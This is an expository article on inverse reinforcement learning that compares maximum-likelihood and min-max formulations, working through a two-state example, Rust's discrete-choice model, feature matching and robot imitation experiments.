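# Maximum-likelihood and min-max inverse reinforcement learning: when the two formulations coincide

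## Inferring a reward from demonstrations: the setting and the terms

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts from the recorded behaviour of an expert, such as a human driver or an existing controller, whose reward is unobserved. It looks for a reward function that explains this behaviour and that a planner can then optimise from scratch. Maximum-likelihood IRL picks the reward that makes the expert's actions most probable, while min-max IRL picks the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best attainable score. Whether the two formulations really differ depends on how much data there is and how random the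 outcomes of actions are.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem of inferring a reward from demonstrations to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether watching an optimal controller could reveal the coefficients of its cost function. Economists took up the problem in the 1970s to infer utility from choices. Stuart Russell posed it for machine learning in 1998, and Ng and Russell derived three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

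### Why anyone wants the reward

Behavioural cloning is a simpler way to imitate an expert than inferring a reward. It fits a policy (a rule for choosing actions) directly to the demonstrated actions, without using a reward or knowledge of how the environment works. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a robotics textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), compares the two approaches using a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy turns right at a particular junction because the expert did, but it has no demonstrated action to copy at a junction the expert never reached. A reward inferred from the same drives might favour roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, and a planner can apply that preference on any street. The expert's policy may also be wrong for the robot if the two have different bodies or capabilities, even when both have the same goal.

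Economists know a version of this argument as the Lucas critique. People's decision rules change when the policy environment changes, so a forecaster who has only fitted the old rules will forecast badly. Cao and colleagues therefore want to recover the specific reward an agent faces, since a reward that merely reproduces current behaviour may predict future behaviour wrongly. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the contrast in terms of dynamics, the rules by which actions change the situation. A cloned policy is tied to the dynamics of its training data, while a reward can in principle carry over to new dynamics. However, demonstrations from a single environment only partly determine the reward, so a reward inferred from them may not carry over.

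Rewards are also hard to write down. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even inserting a peg into a hole from camera images needs a non-trivial reward function. Rewards are much harder to write for walking and driving, yet people do both tasks easily, and a carmaker can gather driving demonstrations from its customers at little cost.

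Researchers now infer rewards for language models for the same reason. Developers normally fine-tune a model directly on written demonstrations and get rewards from preference judgements or automatic checkers. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) instead learn an explicit reward from demonstrations alone, using a small set of features of each response. They report improvements both from reranking a model's answers with this reward and from using it to train the model further.

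A copied policy may work perfectly well for a machine that repeats one task in an unchanging workshop, so a reward is not worth having for every purpose.

### The decision process

The usual model of sequential decisions is the finite-horizon Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a fixed number of steps, T. At step t the agent is in a state sₜ, picks an action aₜ and collects a reward rₜ(sₜ, aₜ). A transition law Pₜ(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. An initial distribution P₀ gives the probability of each starting state. In the basic version of IRL, the learner is given all of this except the reward.

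A transition is deterministic when the state and action allow only one next state, and random otherwise. For example, moving a chess piece is deterministic, while rolling dice to decide how far a counter moves is random.

A policy π gives a probability πₜ(a | s) to each action in each state at each step. It can depend on t, because with a fixed horizon it matters how many steps remain. A trajectory τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …) is one complete run, and a demonstration is a trajectory that the expert produced. The probability of a trajectory is a product in which the agent and the environment take turns:

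P(τ) = P₀(s₁) · π₁(a₁ | s₁) · P₁(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π₂(a₂ | s₂) · …

and so on up to the action at step T. The π factors belong to the agent. The P factors belong to the environment and are the same whatever policy the agent follows.

The occupancy measure μₜ(s, a) of a policy is the probability of being in state s and taking action a at step t when following that policy. The policy's expected return, meaning the expected total reward over the run, is the sum of μₜ(s, a) · rₜ(s, a) over all steps, states and actions. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected return under every reward function of the form rₜ(s, a).

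Two more functions describe how good a position is. The value Vₜ(s) is the return an agent can expect from step t onwards, starting in s. The Q-function Qₜ(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent takes action a first:

Qₜ(s, a) = rₜ(s, a) + Σ Pₜ(s′ | s, a) · Vₜ₊₁(s′),

with the sum over next states s′. After the last step there is nothing left to earn, so the value there is zero. That is what makes these problems solvable by hand: start at the end and work backwards.

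### The two-step example

A very small decision problem is enough to show most of what follows. It has two states, x and y, two actions, a and b, and two steps. (In the example a and b name particular actions; in the general formulas a stands for any action.)

The agent starts in state x. At step one, action a always moves it to state y, while action b leaves it in x or moves it to y, with probability 1/2 each. Neither action gives a reward at this step. At step two, action a gives a reward of θx in x and θy in y, and action b gives a reward of 0 in either state. The run then ends.

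The unknown reward is thus a pair of numbers, θ = (θx, θy), and IRL here means estimating the pair from recorded runs. The first action matters only through the state it leads to. Action a has a deterministic transition, and action b has a random one. There are six possible trajectories, two that begin with a and four that begin with b.

### What a perfect expert leaves undetermined

Suppose first that the expert always takes an action with the highest Q-value. IRL then has a trivial solution, a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under that reward, including the expert's. The same is true of any constant reward. Ng and Russell used the term degeneracy for the existence of a large set of rewards for which the observed policy is optimal.

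Excluding the zero reward does not help much, because many other rewards still fit the demonstrations. In the two-step example with θ = (2, 4), a flawless expert goes to y and takes a there in every demonstration, collecting 4. The expert would follow the same trajectory if θ were (3.9, 4) or (−50, 0.1). However many demonstrations we see, we can infer only that θy is not negative and not less than θx. Cao and colleagues make the general point that if the expert has one best action in each state, a reward that assigns any positive value to that action and zero to the others fits perfectly. Ng and Russell proposed the heuristic of choosing, among the rewards that fit, the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives.

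Assuming a flawless expert also means that a single mistake can rule out the true reward. If the true reward is θ = (2, 4), picking b at step one has probability zero, so a human who does it even once excludes that reward. With a long enough record of human behaviour, the only rewards left may be the trivial ones.

### An expert who is only softly optimal

Both troubles ease if the expert values some randomness. The entropy of a probability distribution p over actions is

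H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a),

with natural logarithms throughout. It is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. Now suppose the expert maximises expected reward plus β times the entropy of the action choices, summed over the steps, for some weight β > 0. The bonus covers only the agent's own choices, each given the state the agent is in at the time. Randomness in the transitions earns nothing. The name for this sum of action entropies is causal entropy.

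Gleave and Toyer read the bonus as a model of random mistakes. Every action gets some probability, so no finite record of an imperfect human's behavior has probability zero. But the model also assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on how much reward the mistake loses, so a driver who avoids a shortcut because they don't know about it will look like a driver who dislikes it.

Deriving the best policy under this objective takes a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q is

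KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(z) log( P(z) / Q(z) ),

the average, over outcomes that follow P, of the log-ratio of the two probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q agree. If Q gives probability zero to something that can happen under P, it is infinite. The order matters. Between a coin that lands heads 28% of the time and a fair coin, the divergence is 0.100 in one direction and 0.108 in the other. For distributions over whole runs the same quantity goes by the name of trajectory KL divergence.

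Consider one state at one step, with the Q-values already worked out for everything that comes after. The agent wants the distribution p that maximises Σ p(a) Q(s, a) + β H(p). Define

V(s) = β log Σ exp( Q(s, a) / β ),

with the sum over actions, and

p\*(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β ).

These p\* values are positive, and the definition of V makes them add up to one, so p\* is a proper distribution. Rearranging its definition gives Q(s, a) = V(s) + β log p\*(a | s). Put that into the agent's objective and it becomes

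V(s) − β KL(p ‖ p\*).

The divergence is never negative and is zero only at p = p\*, so the maximum of the objective is V(s), and only the soft-optimal policy attains it. This uniqueness holds only in states the agent can reach, since what a policy prescribes in unreachable states has no effect. Together with the earlier formula for Q in terms of next-step values, these results give the soft Bellman equations.

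Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, describe the change from the classical theory as replacing the hard maximum with a smooth log-sum-exp. The log-sum-exp tends to the maximum as the weight β shrinks to zero, which recovers the classical equations, and the policy approaches uniform choice as β grows. Belomestny and colleagues write β as λ, as do Cao and colleagues, while Villin and colleagues use its inverse, η = 1/β. Most treatments assume the weight is known. Villin and colleagues show that their guarantees still hold when the assumed value is wrong, with an extra error proportional to the expert's resulting suboptimality.

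### The example by hand

Take θ = (2, 4) and β = 1 and begin at the end. At step two in state x the two actions pay 2 and 0, so

V₂(x) = log(e² + 1) = log 8.389 = 2.127.

In state y their rewards are 4 and 0, so V₂(y) = log(e⁴ + 1) = log 55.598 = 4.018. The entropy bonus puts each value slightly above the largest reward available.

At step one the reward is zero, so each action's Q-value is the expected value of the next state. Action a leads to y and has Q-value 4.018. Action b has Q-value (2.127 + 4.018)/2 = 3.073. The gap is 0.946, and the probability of b is 1/(1 + e^0.946), or about 0.28.

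| Step and state | Q-value of a | Q-value of b | V | Probability of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2, in x | 2 | 0 | 2.127 | 0.119 |
| Step 2, in y | 4 | 0 | 4.018 | 0.018 |
| Step 1, in x | 4.018 | 3.073 | 4.346 | 0.280 |

We compute the occupancy measure by multiplying probabilities. The agent reaches x at step two with probability 0.280 × 1/2 = 0.140 and takes a there with probability 0.881, so the pair (x, a) has occupancy 0.123 at step two. The pair (y, a) has occupancy 0.845. The expected reward is then 2 × 0.123 + 4 × 0.845, about 3.62, and the two steps contribute about 0.72 of entropy. The total is 4.346, the value in the last row of the table. An expert that made no mistakes would earn a reward of 4 with zero entropy, so its total would be lower.

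With θ fixed at (2, 4), raising the weight β to 10 increases the probability of b at step one to 0.486, close to a coin toss. Lowering β to 0.1 reduces it to about one in 22,000. The expert is then practically flawless, but its choices are nearly as uninformative as they are at β = 10.

With β = 1, the expert's imperfect choices reveal information about the reward that a flawless expert's choices would not. In state x at step two, the expert picks a with probability 0.881 and b with probability 0.119. The odds of a over b are e² to 1, and their logarithm is exactly θx = 2, so someone who knew the probabilities exactly could calculate θx. The rewards (3.9, 4) and (−50, 0.1), which a flawless expert's demonstrations could not distinguish from (2, 4), now give visibly different behaviour. The zero reward also no longer fits every expert, because its soft-optimal policy picks a and b with equal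 probability at both steps and so fits only an expert who does the same.

The example is easier than the general case because it fixes the reward for b at zero in advance. Without such restrictions, as Belomestny and colleagues stress, different rewards can have the same soft-optimal policy, even though each reward has only one.

### Knowing the expert exactly, and knowing a sample

Calculating θx from the odds required the expert's exact probabilities, but demonstrations only approximate them. Statistics distinguishes a population value from an estimate based on a sample. For example, the share of all voters who favour a candidate is a fixed number. A pollster who asks a thousand voters gets an estimate that is usually close to that number but varies with which thousand are asked.

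IRL has the same two levels. At the population level, an objective averages over the expert's true distribution of trajectories, as if there were unlimited demonstrations. At the empirical level, it averages over the n recorded demonstrations, which are usually assumed to be independent runs of the same policy. For well-behaved objectives, the empirical objective approaches the population objective as n grows. The two differ for any given n, and methods that agree at the population level can in principle respond differently to random variation in a sample.

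In the two-step example, a set of ten demonstrations contains choice b at step one about 2.8 times on average, but roughly one set in 27 never contains it. With a hundred demonstrations, the observed share of b typically differs from 0.28 by about 0.045.

That error comes from the expert's own choices. A second error comes from random transitions. Of a hundred runs, about 28 begin with b, and each of those then goes to x or y with equal probability. The expected share that lands in x is one half, but with 28 runs the observed share typically differs from that by about 0.09. The expert doesn't control these outcomes, and they give no information about the reward to a learner who already knows the probabilities, but they still affect the data. If every transition were deterministic, this second error would vanish, and the starting state and the list of actions would be a complete record of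 the run.

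## The maximum-likelihood formulation and the case for it

Maximum-likelihood IRL treats the demonstrations as a statistical sample and the reward as the unknown parameter of the distribution behind them. Each candidate reward r has one soft-optimal policy, and that policy gives every demonstrated action a probability, pᵣ(aₜ | sₜ). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the estimate as the reward in a chosen class that minimises

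(1/n) Σᵢ [ −Σₜ log pᵣ(aₜ | sₜ) ],

where the outer sum runs over the n demonstrations and the inner sum over the steps of each one. The quantity in square brackets is the loss of a single demonstration. It is small when the policy makes the expert's choices likely.

Behavioural cloning can minimise the same expression, with the policy itself as the thing to choose. IRL admits only policies that are soft-optimal for some reward in the class. In the two-step example, a cloned policy has three free numbers: the probability of b at step one, and its probability at step two in x and in y. IRL has only θx and θy to adjust. With β = 1 these are the log-odds of a over b at step two, as before, and they fix the log-odds at step one as

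[ log(1 + exp θy) − log(1 + exp θx) ] / 2.

The expert's first choice is therefore evidence about what the expert wants at step two.

### Where the transition probabilities go

The logarithm of a demonstration's full probability is a sum of three parts:

log P₀(s₁) + Σ log Pₜ(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) + Σ log pᵣ(aₜ | sₜ).

Only the last part contains r. The other two add the same amount to every candidate's score, so they have no effect on which candidate wins, and the objective leaves them out. (Econometricians often have to estimate the transition law as well. If it shares unknown parameters with the reward, its factor has to stay in.)

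The transition law still affects pᵣ, because the Q-values inside the policy average over next states. Take θ = (2, 4) and β = 1, and suppose the agent picks b, stays in x and then picks a. The two choices have probabilities 0.280 and 0.881, so the loss is 1.40. The loss omits the 1/2 chance of staying in x because that factor is the same under every θ. If b instead leaves the agent in x with probability 0.9, picking b is worth less, so its probability drops to 0.154 and the loss of the same run rises to 2.00.

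Raising θx from 2 to 3 cuts the loss of the run just described from 1.40 to 1.01, since both of its choices become more likely, but it raises the loss of the run that goes straight to y and picks a there from 0.35 to 0.50. Averaged over the expert's true distribution of runs, the loss is 0.721 at (2, 4) and 0.750 at (3, 4). The first figure is the expert's causal entropy, and the difference of about 0.03 is the trajectory KL divergence from the expert to the policy for (3, 4). For every reward, the average loss is the expert's causal entropy plus the trajectory KL divergence from the expert to that reward's policy, so with unlimited data maximum-likelihood IRL picks the reward that minimizes this divergence.

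### A planning problem inside a fitting problem

Computing the loss for a candidate reward requires finding its soft-optimal policy, so the problem has two levels. At the upper level, an optimiser adjusts the reward to make the demonstrations more likely. At the lower level, a planner solves the decision process for each candidate reward. With two states and two steps, the lower level takes a few lines of arithmetic, but for a walking robot it is a full reinforcement-learning problem for each candidate. Most work on the method has tried to avoid this computation.

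### Rust's model of discrete choice

Economists arrived at this likelihood first, through a model of dynamic discrete choice that John Rust published in 1987. Researchers have since applied such models to retirement, careers, mammography and car ownership. Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the model had to explain why people in the same recorded state choose differently, which flawless agents would not do.

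Rust's answer was that the agent sees something missing from the record. Before each choice, the agent receives a private taste shock ε(a) for every action, then takes the action with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a). A commuter who drives today instead of taking the train may have a heavy parcel that isn't recorded in the data. An observer who can't see the shocks can only assign each action a probability, even though the agent has a definite reason for its choice.

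If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, these probabilities have a simple formula. The chance that a Gumbel shock falls below z is exp(−exp(−(z − m)/β)), where m sets the location (chosen here to make the average shock zero) and β sets the spread. For the largest total to fall below z, every Q(s, a) + ε(a) must do so. Multiplying the probabilities over actions adds up the inner exponentials and gives

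exp(−exp(−(z − m − V(s))/β)), with V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/β).

So the largest total also has a Gumbel distribution, shifted by V(s), and its mean is V(s), the same log-sum-exp value that the entropy bonus gave.

The choice probabilities take one more step. The density for action a winning with total z is the density of a's own total at z, times the probability that every other total is below z. When the Gumbel formulas go in, this product equals

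exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β) × (the density of the largest total at z).

The first factor does not depend on z and the density integrates to one, so action a is chosen with probability exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β), which is the soft-optimal policy.

Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two models also agree over whole runs, so no amount of data on states and actions can distinguish an agent with Gumbel shocks from one that values entropy. In Rust's model, the entropy term is the average shock for the action the agent takes. In state x at step two with θx = 2, the agent picks b 12% of the time, and when it does, the shock for b averages 2.13. When it picks a, the shock for a averages 0.13. The overall average is 0.365, which is the entropy of the choice.

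Rawat and Rust prefer the shock reading because they see no clear reason for people to care about the entropy of their own decisions. But they concede that researchers choose the shock distribution for computational reasons, since normally distributed shocks would give no closed formula. The usual assumption that shocks are independent from one period to the next is also restrictive, because it rules out private tastes that persist.

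### Rust's algorithm and its cost

Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm uses one loop for each of the two levels. The outer loop proposes reward parameters, the inner loop solves the soft Bellman equations for them, and the outer loop then computes the likelihood and updates the parameters to increase it. These models usually have no last period to work back from, so the inner loop looks for a fixed point, which is a value function that the Bellman equations return unchanged. Future rewards are discounted by a factor γ < 1 per period, so each pass through the equations multiplies the remaining error by at most γ.

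Newton's method needs fewer passes, but according to Rawat and Rust, the number of operations in each pass grows with the cube of the number of states. A grid with ten points in each of six dimensions has a million states, so one pass would take on the order of 10¹⁸ operations, and the outer loop requires many passes.

Economists found approximations that need less computation. In 1993 Hotz and Miller estimated the choice probabilities from the data and used them in place of a solved policy. This avoids the inner loop, but noise in the first estimate carries over to the reward. In 2002 Aguirregabiria and Mira repeated the procedure, starting each round from the policy fitted in the last. The repeated version typically needs fewer than ten rounds, and it converges to Rust's estimate if the first guess at the policy is close enough. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*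 (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) puts these methods and those of machine learning into a common framework.

### Early likelihood methods in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers arrived at likelihood separately, and at first used a different model of action. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL of 2007 used a softmax over ordinary Q-values, so the modelled agent can make a mistake now but plans as if it will take the best action at every later step. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, maximised the same kind of likelihood by gradient ascent.

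The difference can matter, as it does in the two-step example with θ = (−2, 0). The best available reward at step two is 0 in either state, so the ordinary Q-values tie at step one and b has probability 0.5. The same holds for any other negative θx, so the first choice gives no information about how bad action a is in x. Because the soft-optimal agent allows for the chance of taking a in x later, the soft values are 0.127 in x and 0.693 in y, and the probability of b is 0.43.

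Ordinary Q-values are also not differentiable where the best action changes, which complicates the gradient. Ratia and colleagues used a gradient formula that holds almost everywhere, and an approximation that needs less computation because it assumes a small change in reward does not change the policy. On a grid world and a sailing simulator, maximum likelihood did best among the methods they compared.

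They contrast it with policy matching, which Neu and Szepesvári introduced in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) and which minimises squared differences between policies. Rawat and Rust credit Babes-Vroman and co-authors (2011) with making the likelihood interpretation explicit. A theorem about soft-optimal policies does not automatically apply to these early estimators, even those called "maximum likelihood".

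### The case for likelihood

Supporters of the maximum-likelihood formulation like that it gives a complete model of behaviour. The fitted policy and the transition law together assign a probability to every possible run, so a researcher can simulate new runs, predict held-out choices, and measure the prediction error.

As Rawat and Rust point out, the standard results on the efficiency of maximum likelihood also apply to this formulation, because the soft values, and therefore the likelihood, change smoothly with the reward parameters. Efficiency means that no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller typical error in large samples.

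In the two-step example, the theory predicts standard errors of about 0.20 for θx and 0.19 for θy from a thousand demonstrations. Estimating each parameter from the observed odds at step two alone would give about 0.26 for both. The improvement comes from the first choice, which is informative only because the model links it to later rewards. This assumes that the expert is soft-optimal for some reward in the class, with the right β. If that is false, the link can also introduce error into the estimates.

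The definition allows the reward to be a neural network as well as a weighted sum of features, provided that a planner can find the soft-optimal policy. However, the likelihood may have several local optima. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that random transitions alone can make the problem nonconvex on finite data.

Economists value this approach mainly because it can predict what people would do under rules that nobody has tried. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past data cannot show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and co-authors (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated alternatives, whose predicted effects depend on the accuracy of those estimates. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax left most citizens better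 off, raised total revenue from cars and reduced carbon dioxide emissions.

### A single loop instead of two

Cost was still the main objection when Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, proposed to stop solving the planning problem at every step. They work with an infinite horizon and β = 1, and maximise the discounted log-likelihood

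L(θ) = E[ Σ γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ],

where π_θ is the soft-optimal policy for the reward with parameters θ and the average is over the expert's runs. The factor γᵗ gives later choices less weight, so for γ < 1 this is a weighted version of the log-probability of the choices.

The derivatives of the value function cancel, so the objective's gradient is the expected discounted sum of the reward's gradient along the expert's runs, minus the same expectation along runs of π_θ. In the two-step example (without discounting), suppose the current guess for (θx, θy) is (3, 4) and the true value is (2, 4). At step two, the expert is in x and takes a with probability 0.123, while the policy for the current guess does so with probability 0.182, so the gradient lowers θx. For y, the probabilities are 0.845 for the expert and 0.795 for the policy, so the gradient raises θy.

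Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the soft Q-function of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Replace the policy with one proportional to exp(Q).
3. Draw one trajectory from the expert and one from the new policy.
4. Add up the discounted reward gradients along each trajectory, and move θ by a small multiple of the difference.

Step 2 improves the policy but does not make it soft-optimal for the current reward, so the gradient in step 4 is biased. The proof shows that this bias stays small if the reward steps are short enough, because each policy step shrinks the policy's error by the factor γ and each reward step adds at most a constant times its own length to that error.

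With step sizes proportional to 1/√K over K rounds, the average squared length of the gradient falls in proportion to 1/√K, so getting it below ε takes on the order of ε⁻² rounds.

A small gradient means the reward is near a stationary point, which could be a poor local optimum. If the reward is linear in fixed features, every stationary point is a global optimum, by a duality theorem in the same paper. The theory also assumes exact soft Q-functions, whereas the experiments used neural networks and soft actor-critic, a standard deep reinforcement-learning method. Zeng and colleagues described their result as the first finite-time guarantee for IRL with nonlinear rewards.

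### The robot experiments

Zeng and colleagues tested the algorithm on five simulated robots in the physics engine MuJoCo, using a single expert trajectory for each. One version learned a reward that depends on the state alone, and the other learned a reward that depends on state and action. They compared the algorithm with methods including behavioural cloning, GAIL (which trains a policy against a classifier trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's) and f-IRL (which fits a reward so that the policy visits states as often as the expert does). The scores are true rewards, averaged over six random seeds.

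| Robot | Cloning | GAIL | f-IRL | Likelihood, state only | Likelihood, state and action | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 20 | 2,816 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | −2 | 3,302 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 1,113 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 1,154 | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 78 | 3,016 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

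On every robot, one of the two likelihood versions scores highest among the learned policies, at 84% to 101% of the expert's score. Behavior cloning from one trajectory fails almost completely. The lead over f-IRL is much less certain. It is clearly larger than the reported error margins only on Ant, and on Hopper it is 47 points, while the margins for both methods exceed 230. With ten expert trajectories, f-IRL beats both likelihood versions on Hopper and Humanoid. The methods also differ in much more than their objectives, so we can't tell from the table whether the likelihood objective is responsible for the good scores.

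The transfer experiments test whether the learned reward is useful for a different body. The expert was a simulated four-legged ant, and the learner was an ant with two legs disabled. With rewards learned on the healthy ant and reused on the disabled one, the likelihood method scored 188, f-IRL scored 156, and AIRL, an adversarial method designed for transfer, scored 130. IQ-Learn, which learns a Q-function and derives the reward from it, scored −1. Training directly on the true reward gave 320. When the learner instead trained on the disabled ant from the healthy ant's demonstrations, the likelihood method scored 222 and f-IRL 189. The ordering supports the argument for learning an explicit reward, although the likelihood method's reward from the healthy ant gave only 59% of the score achieved with the true reward.

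### What has changed since 2022

The algorithm needs a simulator or a real environment to train in, which its designers listed as a limitation. Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, outlined an extension to logged data. They also allowed for approximate Q-functions, which add an error term to the bound. They identified the objective that the update follows on a finite dataset, which differs from the empirical likelihood when transitions are random, and proved convergence to its best solution for linear rewards. One constant in their bound grows with the square root of the number of states times the number of actions, so the guarantee is weakest for the large problems that motivated the work.

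Rawat and Rust cite a 2026 method from econometrics, by Oğuz and Bray, that removes the inner loop by rewriting the Bellman equation in a dual form. The method accepts neural-network rewards, and Oğuz and Bray report speedups of up to a thousandfold.

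## The min-max formulation and the case for it

Min-max IRL scores a candidate reward by how much the best policy under that reward would outperform the expert. If the best policy would do much better, the expert was probably pursuing a different reward.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write the objective as a minimum over rewards r in the chosen class of a maximum over policies π:

min over r, max over π of [ return of π − average return of the expert + β H(π) ].

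Both returns are under r, and H(π) is the causal entropy of π. The expert's return doesn't depend on π, so the inner maximum is just the best regularised value J\*(r), the most that any policy can collect in reward and entropy bonus together. The problem is therefore to minimise

J\*(r) − (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ rₜ(sₜ, aₜ),

where the sums run over the demonstrations and their steps. In the two-step example, J\* is the value of the starting state. With β = 1 and an expert who is soft-optimal for θ = (2, 4), four candidate rewards compare as follows when data are unlimited.

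| Candidate (θx, θy) | J\* | Expert's return | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 |
| (2, 4) | 4.346 | 3.625 | 0.721 |
| (3, 4) | 4.498 | 3.748 | 0.750 |
| (20, 40) | 40.000 | 36.250 | 3.750 |

The true reward has the smallest difference. It is not zero because the objective gives the expert no entropy bonus. The expert's causal entropy is 0.721, and this amount is part of every entry in the last column. What remains is the expert's real shortfall, which is 0 at (2, 4) and 0.028 at (3, 4). Rewards that are too large make the expert's occasional mistakes look expensive. (The differences for (2, 4) and (3, 4) are also the average likelihood losses of those two rewards, for a reason that a later section proves.)

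The objective can be read as a game in which one player picks a reward to make the difference small, and the other sees the reward and picks the policy that makes the difference as large as possible. Without the entropy bonus, the reward player could always choose the trivial reward of zero. When the bonus is included, the policy player responds to a zero reward by acting at random and gets 2 log 2 = 1.386.

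### Matching features

The game grew out of 2004 work by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng that started with the policy. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of states and actions, so a policy's expected return is the same weighted sum of its expected feature totals. Gleave and Toyer point out that a policy with the expert's expected feature totals therefore earns the expert's expected return under the true reward, whatever the true weights are. This means a learner can do as well as the expert without recovering the true reward.

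The two-step example has two features, which indicate whether the agent takes action a in x and whether it takes a in y at step two. The expert's expected totals are 0.123 and 0.845.

A learner whose totals are close to these can fall only slightly short of the expert. Abbeel and Ng limited the vector of weights to length one. Ho and Ermon (2016) explain in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that, for this class of rewards, the largest possible shortfall is the Euclidean distance between the learner's and the expert's vectors of totals. A learner that always picks a has totals of 0 and 1, which are 0.198 away from the expert's, so it falls short by at most 0.198 under any reward in the class. The shortfall is largest under the reward that gives about 0.62 for a in x and −0.78 for a in y.

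In 2007, Umar Syed and Robert Schapire explicitly treated the problem as a zero-sum game, with a different class of rewards in which the feature weights are non-negative and add up to one. This restriction makes sense if we know that every feature is desirable. The worst-case reward for a policy then puts all its weight on the feature where the policy compares least favourably with the expert.

In this game the learner can beat the expert by picking b at step one with probability 0.279 and always picking a at step two. Its totals are then 0.139 and 0.861, each 0.016 above the expert's, so its return is 0.016 higher under every reward in the class. A learner that only matched features would earn the same return as the expert and lose just as much to mistakes.

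### Reward weights as multipliers

Many policies can have the same feature totals. A policy in the two-step example has three free probabilities but only two totals to match. One matching policy never picks b in x, and another never picks b in y. In 2010 Brian Ziebart, Andrew Bagnell and Anind Dey proposed choosing the matching policy with the highest causal entropy, on the principle that we should assume nothing beyond the constraints when making a prediction.

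The reward comes out of this problem as a by-product. Write φ(π) for the vector of a policy's expected feature totals and φ(E) for the expert's. The problem is to maximise H(π) subject to φ(π) = φ(E). The standard method gives each constraint a multiplier, a price for violating it, and collects the prices in a vector θ:

Λ(π, θ) = H(π) + θ · ( φ(π) − φ(E) ).

Hold θ fixed and maximise over policies. The term θ · φ(π) is the expected return of π under the reward θ · φ(s, a), so this is the planning problem with β = 1. Its solution is the soft-optimal policy for that reward, which we can call π_θ, and its value is

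g(θ) = J\*(θ) − θ · φ(E).

This is the min-max objective for linear rewards, so the reward weights are the multipliers.

Minimising g solves the original problem. Any policy that matches the expert's features has Λ(π, θ) = H(π), because the second term vanishes, so its entropy is at most g(θ) for every θ. The gradient of g is φ(π_θ) − φ(E). Where the gradient is zero, π_θ matches the features and has entropy exactly g(θ), so no other matching policy has higher entropy. Weighting the entropy by β instead of 1 multiplies the fitted rewards by β and leaves the policy unchanged, provided the reward class puts no limit on the weights θ.

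In the example, the policy that never picks b in x has causal entropy 0.696, and the one that never picks b in y has 0.699. The soft-optimal policy for (2, 4) attains the maximum, 0.721. An algorithm can find this policy by alternately planning for the current weights and taking a small step against the gradient. At the starting weights θ = (0, 0), the policy's totals are 0.125 and 0.375. The first step therefore raises θy and leaves θx almost unchanged, although the true θx is 2. As θy rises, the policy visits x less often, its first total drops below the expert's, and θx starts to rise.

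*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) extends this derivation to very large populations in which each agent responds to the behaviour of the whole population. For linear rewards, the problem in the multipliers is again convex, and gradient descent with a constant step size provably solves it.

### Which player moves first

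In the min-max objective the reward player moves first. Abbeel and Ng, and Syed and Schapire, had the policy player move first and then looked for the worst reward. The policy player does at least as well moving second as it does moving first. Whether the order matters depends on the class of rewards.

In the two-step example without an entropy bonus, the order of play matters if the class contains only the rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the reward player moves first, its best choice is (0, 1), under which an optimal policy earns 1 and the expert earns 0.845, a difference of 0.155. If the policy player moves first, the largest difference it can guarantee is 0.016, using the policy from Syed and Schapire's game. The order no longer matters if the class also contains every weighted average of the two rewards. The reward player can then choose (0.5, 0.5), under which the expert earns 0.484 and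 no policy can earn more than 0.5, so the difference is 0.016 in either order.

Maurice Sion's 1958 minimax theorem gives general conditions under which min-max and max-min have the same value. Both players must choose from convex sets, which contain every weighted average of their members, and at least one set must be compact (closed and bounded, if each choice is a finite list of numbers). The payoff must be continuous, convex in the minimising player's choice and concave in the maximising player's.

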